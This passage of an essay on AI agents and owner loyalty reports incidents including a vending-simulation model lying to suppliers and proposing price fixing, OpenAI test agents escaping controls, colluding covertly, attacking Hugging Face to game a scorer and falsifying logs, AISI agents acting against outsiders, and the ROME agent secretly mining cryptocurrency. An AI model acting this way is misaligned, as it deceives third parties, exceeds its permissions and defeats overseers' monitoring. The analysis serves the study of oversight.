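Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. Not all of its bad faith hurt the public, because when a seller breaks a truce in a price war, its rivals lose sales but customers get cheaper drinks.

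The owner gained from all this at the expense of suppliers, customers and rivals. Whether the agents disobeyed is less clear. According to Claude World, their instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance, and taken literally, they complied. But an agent can follow its instructions to the letter and still fail to serve its principal's interests. A real owner might be horrified to learn that its agent had exposed the company to prosecution.

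The agents lied to suppliers and rivals, but the profits still ended up in the owner's account. This could give some support to sceptics about AI wealth, but it doesn't show that the agents were loyal, because in Vending-Bench the owner's balance is also the agent's score. An agent that cared only about its score would leave the money there too, since diverting it would lower the score and the agent would have no use for the money once the simulated year ended.

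The results also show a gap in the argument that buyers drop agents that cheat. A shop owner has much less reason to drop an agent that cheats suppliers on the shop's behalf than one that cheats the shop itself. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have preferred an earlier model to the better-behaved Opus 4.8.

### Attacks on outside organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

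Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

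A mistake in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. The agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and within hours they had worked out how to produce answers it would accept. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to evade, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

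Nobody seems to have gained from the attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face both suffered, and the agents found no general way to fool the scorer during the days that METR studied. The agents used someone else's property without authorisation when they ran code on computing power that a customer of another cloud company had rented, but they did so to pursue a passing score.

The incident is relevant to AI wealth mainly for what it suggests about coordination. Economists' models usually assume that each agent looks after its own payoff, but some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others looked for agents that were nearly out of time and pressed them to take such risks. A bonus for completing its own task would do little to restrain an agent willing to fail that task for the group.

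METR estimates that when the attack began, more than 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help their peers. This is worrying for an owner who expects AI agents to report each other's misconduct.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the message board. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and it describes those systems as often unreliable.

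In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had disguised some of what they did, so some of the records were false. METR found only small tests of this kind, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the scorer rather than people. But a record such as the activity log that Delaware would require of AI-run companies would be useful only if the AI system couldn't rewrite it.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the agents' behaviour is better evidence of what such systems may do with few restraints than of what OpenAI's customers should expect.

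The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar problem in the same month. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test and contained the incident within about an hour. Agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the internet 19 times, across 10 of 122 runs. The technical paper dates the activity to between 25 and 28 July, so it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm outside its systems, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog (Willison (2026)).

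It is less clear that these agents disobeyed anyone. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards. It also hadn't explicitly told them what was off limits, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Most human contractors would know, without being told, not to attack strangers. An agent that needs to be told may not be disloyal, but its principal can't rely on it to fill gaps in its instructions.

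### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The closest real parallel to the disloyal fund manager is an AI agent called ROME. A research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training it to write software and use other computer tools. During training, ROME used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Miners do calculations for a digital currency's network, which sends new coins as a reward to whatever account the miner names.

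*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on ROME, describes how the team discovered the mining. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the violations recurred and coincided with training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it to.

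The owner lost computing power that it was paying for. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't say how much the agent mined or whose wallet the coins were for, so it is unknown whether the agent gained anything. The agent may have been trying to acquire resources for later use. It may also have been copying something from its training data, since attackers often install mining software on cloud servers they have broken into. The team calls the behaviour a side effect of using tools freely under reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. This explains when the behaviour appeared, but not what the agent would have done with the money.

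To grow rich this way, the agent would have needed to reach the wallet after the training episode ended, or to leave instructions for a later copy. The coins would also have had to be worth something. Wasteful diversion can cost owners a lot without making AI systems much richer. Suppose the agent used 100 processors for ten hours, and each rented for $2 an hour. The owner would lose $2,000 of computing power, but if the coins were worth $200, the agent would have only $200 to reinvest.

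The case gives some support to economists who trust enforcement. An ordinary firewall caught the agent, and it did not depend on any AI system being loyal. But the firewall reacted to network traffic, so it would have missed the agent using the same processors for a project that needed no outside connection. To catch that, the team would have had to notice that its training was slightly slower than expected.

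The researchers responded by tightening the restrictions on the agent, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). They also trained it on tasks that contained security traps, together with safe ways to complete them. This training could have made the agent less inclined to misuse computers, or only better at recognising when its trainers were looking for misuse.

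### Why good behaviour is hard to interpret

Among these cases, only ROME's mining looks like an AI system acquiring money at its owner's expense. A sceptic could reasonably point out that agents have now handled many transactions and that documented embezzlement is hard to find. This record is reassuring only to the extent that a disloyal system would have behaved differently in the same trials.

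Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is disloyal, and that a loyal system would take nothing in 95 per cent of trials. If a disloyal system would take nothing in only half of trials, one clean trial lowers the chance of disloyalty to about 12 per cent. If the disloyal system recognises the trials and also takes nothing in 95 per cent of them, the chance stays at 20 per cent, however many times the researchers repeat the trial.

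Bad behaviour in a simulation is ambiguous too, because it may not carry over to real work. The models in Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, and people who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie to their employers. Andon Labs' co-founder thought this comparison was weaker for AI, because it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. In the AISI incident, agents in a test acted against real people, which is a reason to take his concern seriously.

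Trials that are short or involve little money are especially poor tests of whether an AI system is patient. A disloyal system might take nothing until it controlled a million dollars and nobody was checking the invoices. Running a vending machine with 2,000 dollars in sales would never give it that opportunity, however long the trial lasted. A system pursuing long-term wealth would also have no reason to save in a simulation that ends after a year.

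The known incidents are also a biased sample because they include only those that somebody noticed. If developers correct diversions as clumsy as ROME's mining, fewer incidents will be recorded, even if more careful diversions continue.

A more informative trial would let an agent keep something, such as unused computing time that carried over from one job to the next, and would make it easy to claim more than a job needed. Researchers could then compare the agent's claims when it had reason to expect an audit with its claims when it didn't. If it claimed more when it had no reason to expect one, its honesty would depend on being watched. Equal claims would be reassuring, unless the agent had worked out that it was being tested.
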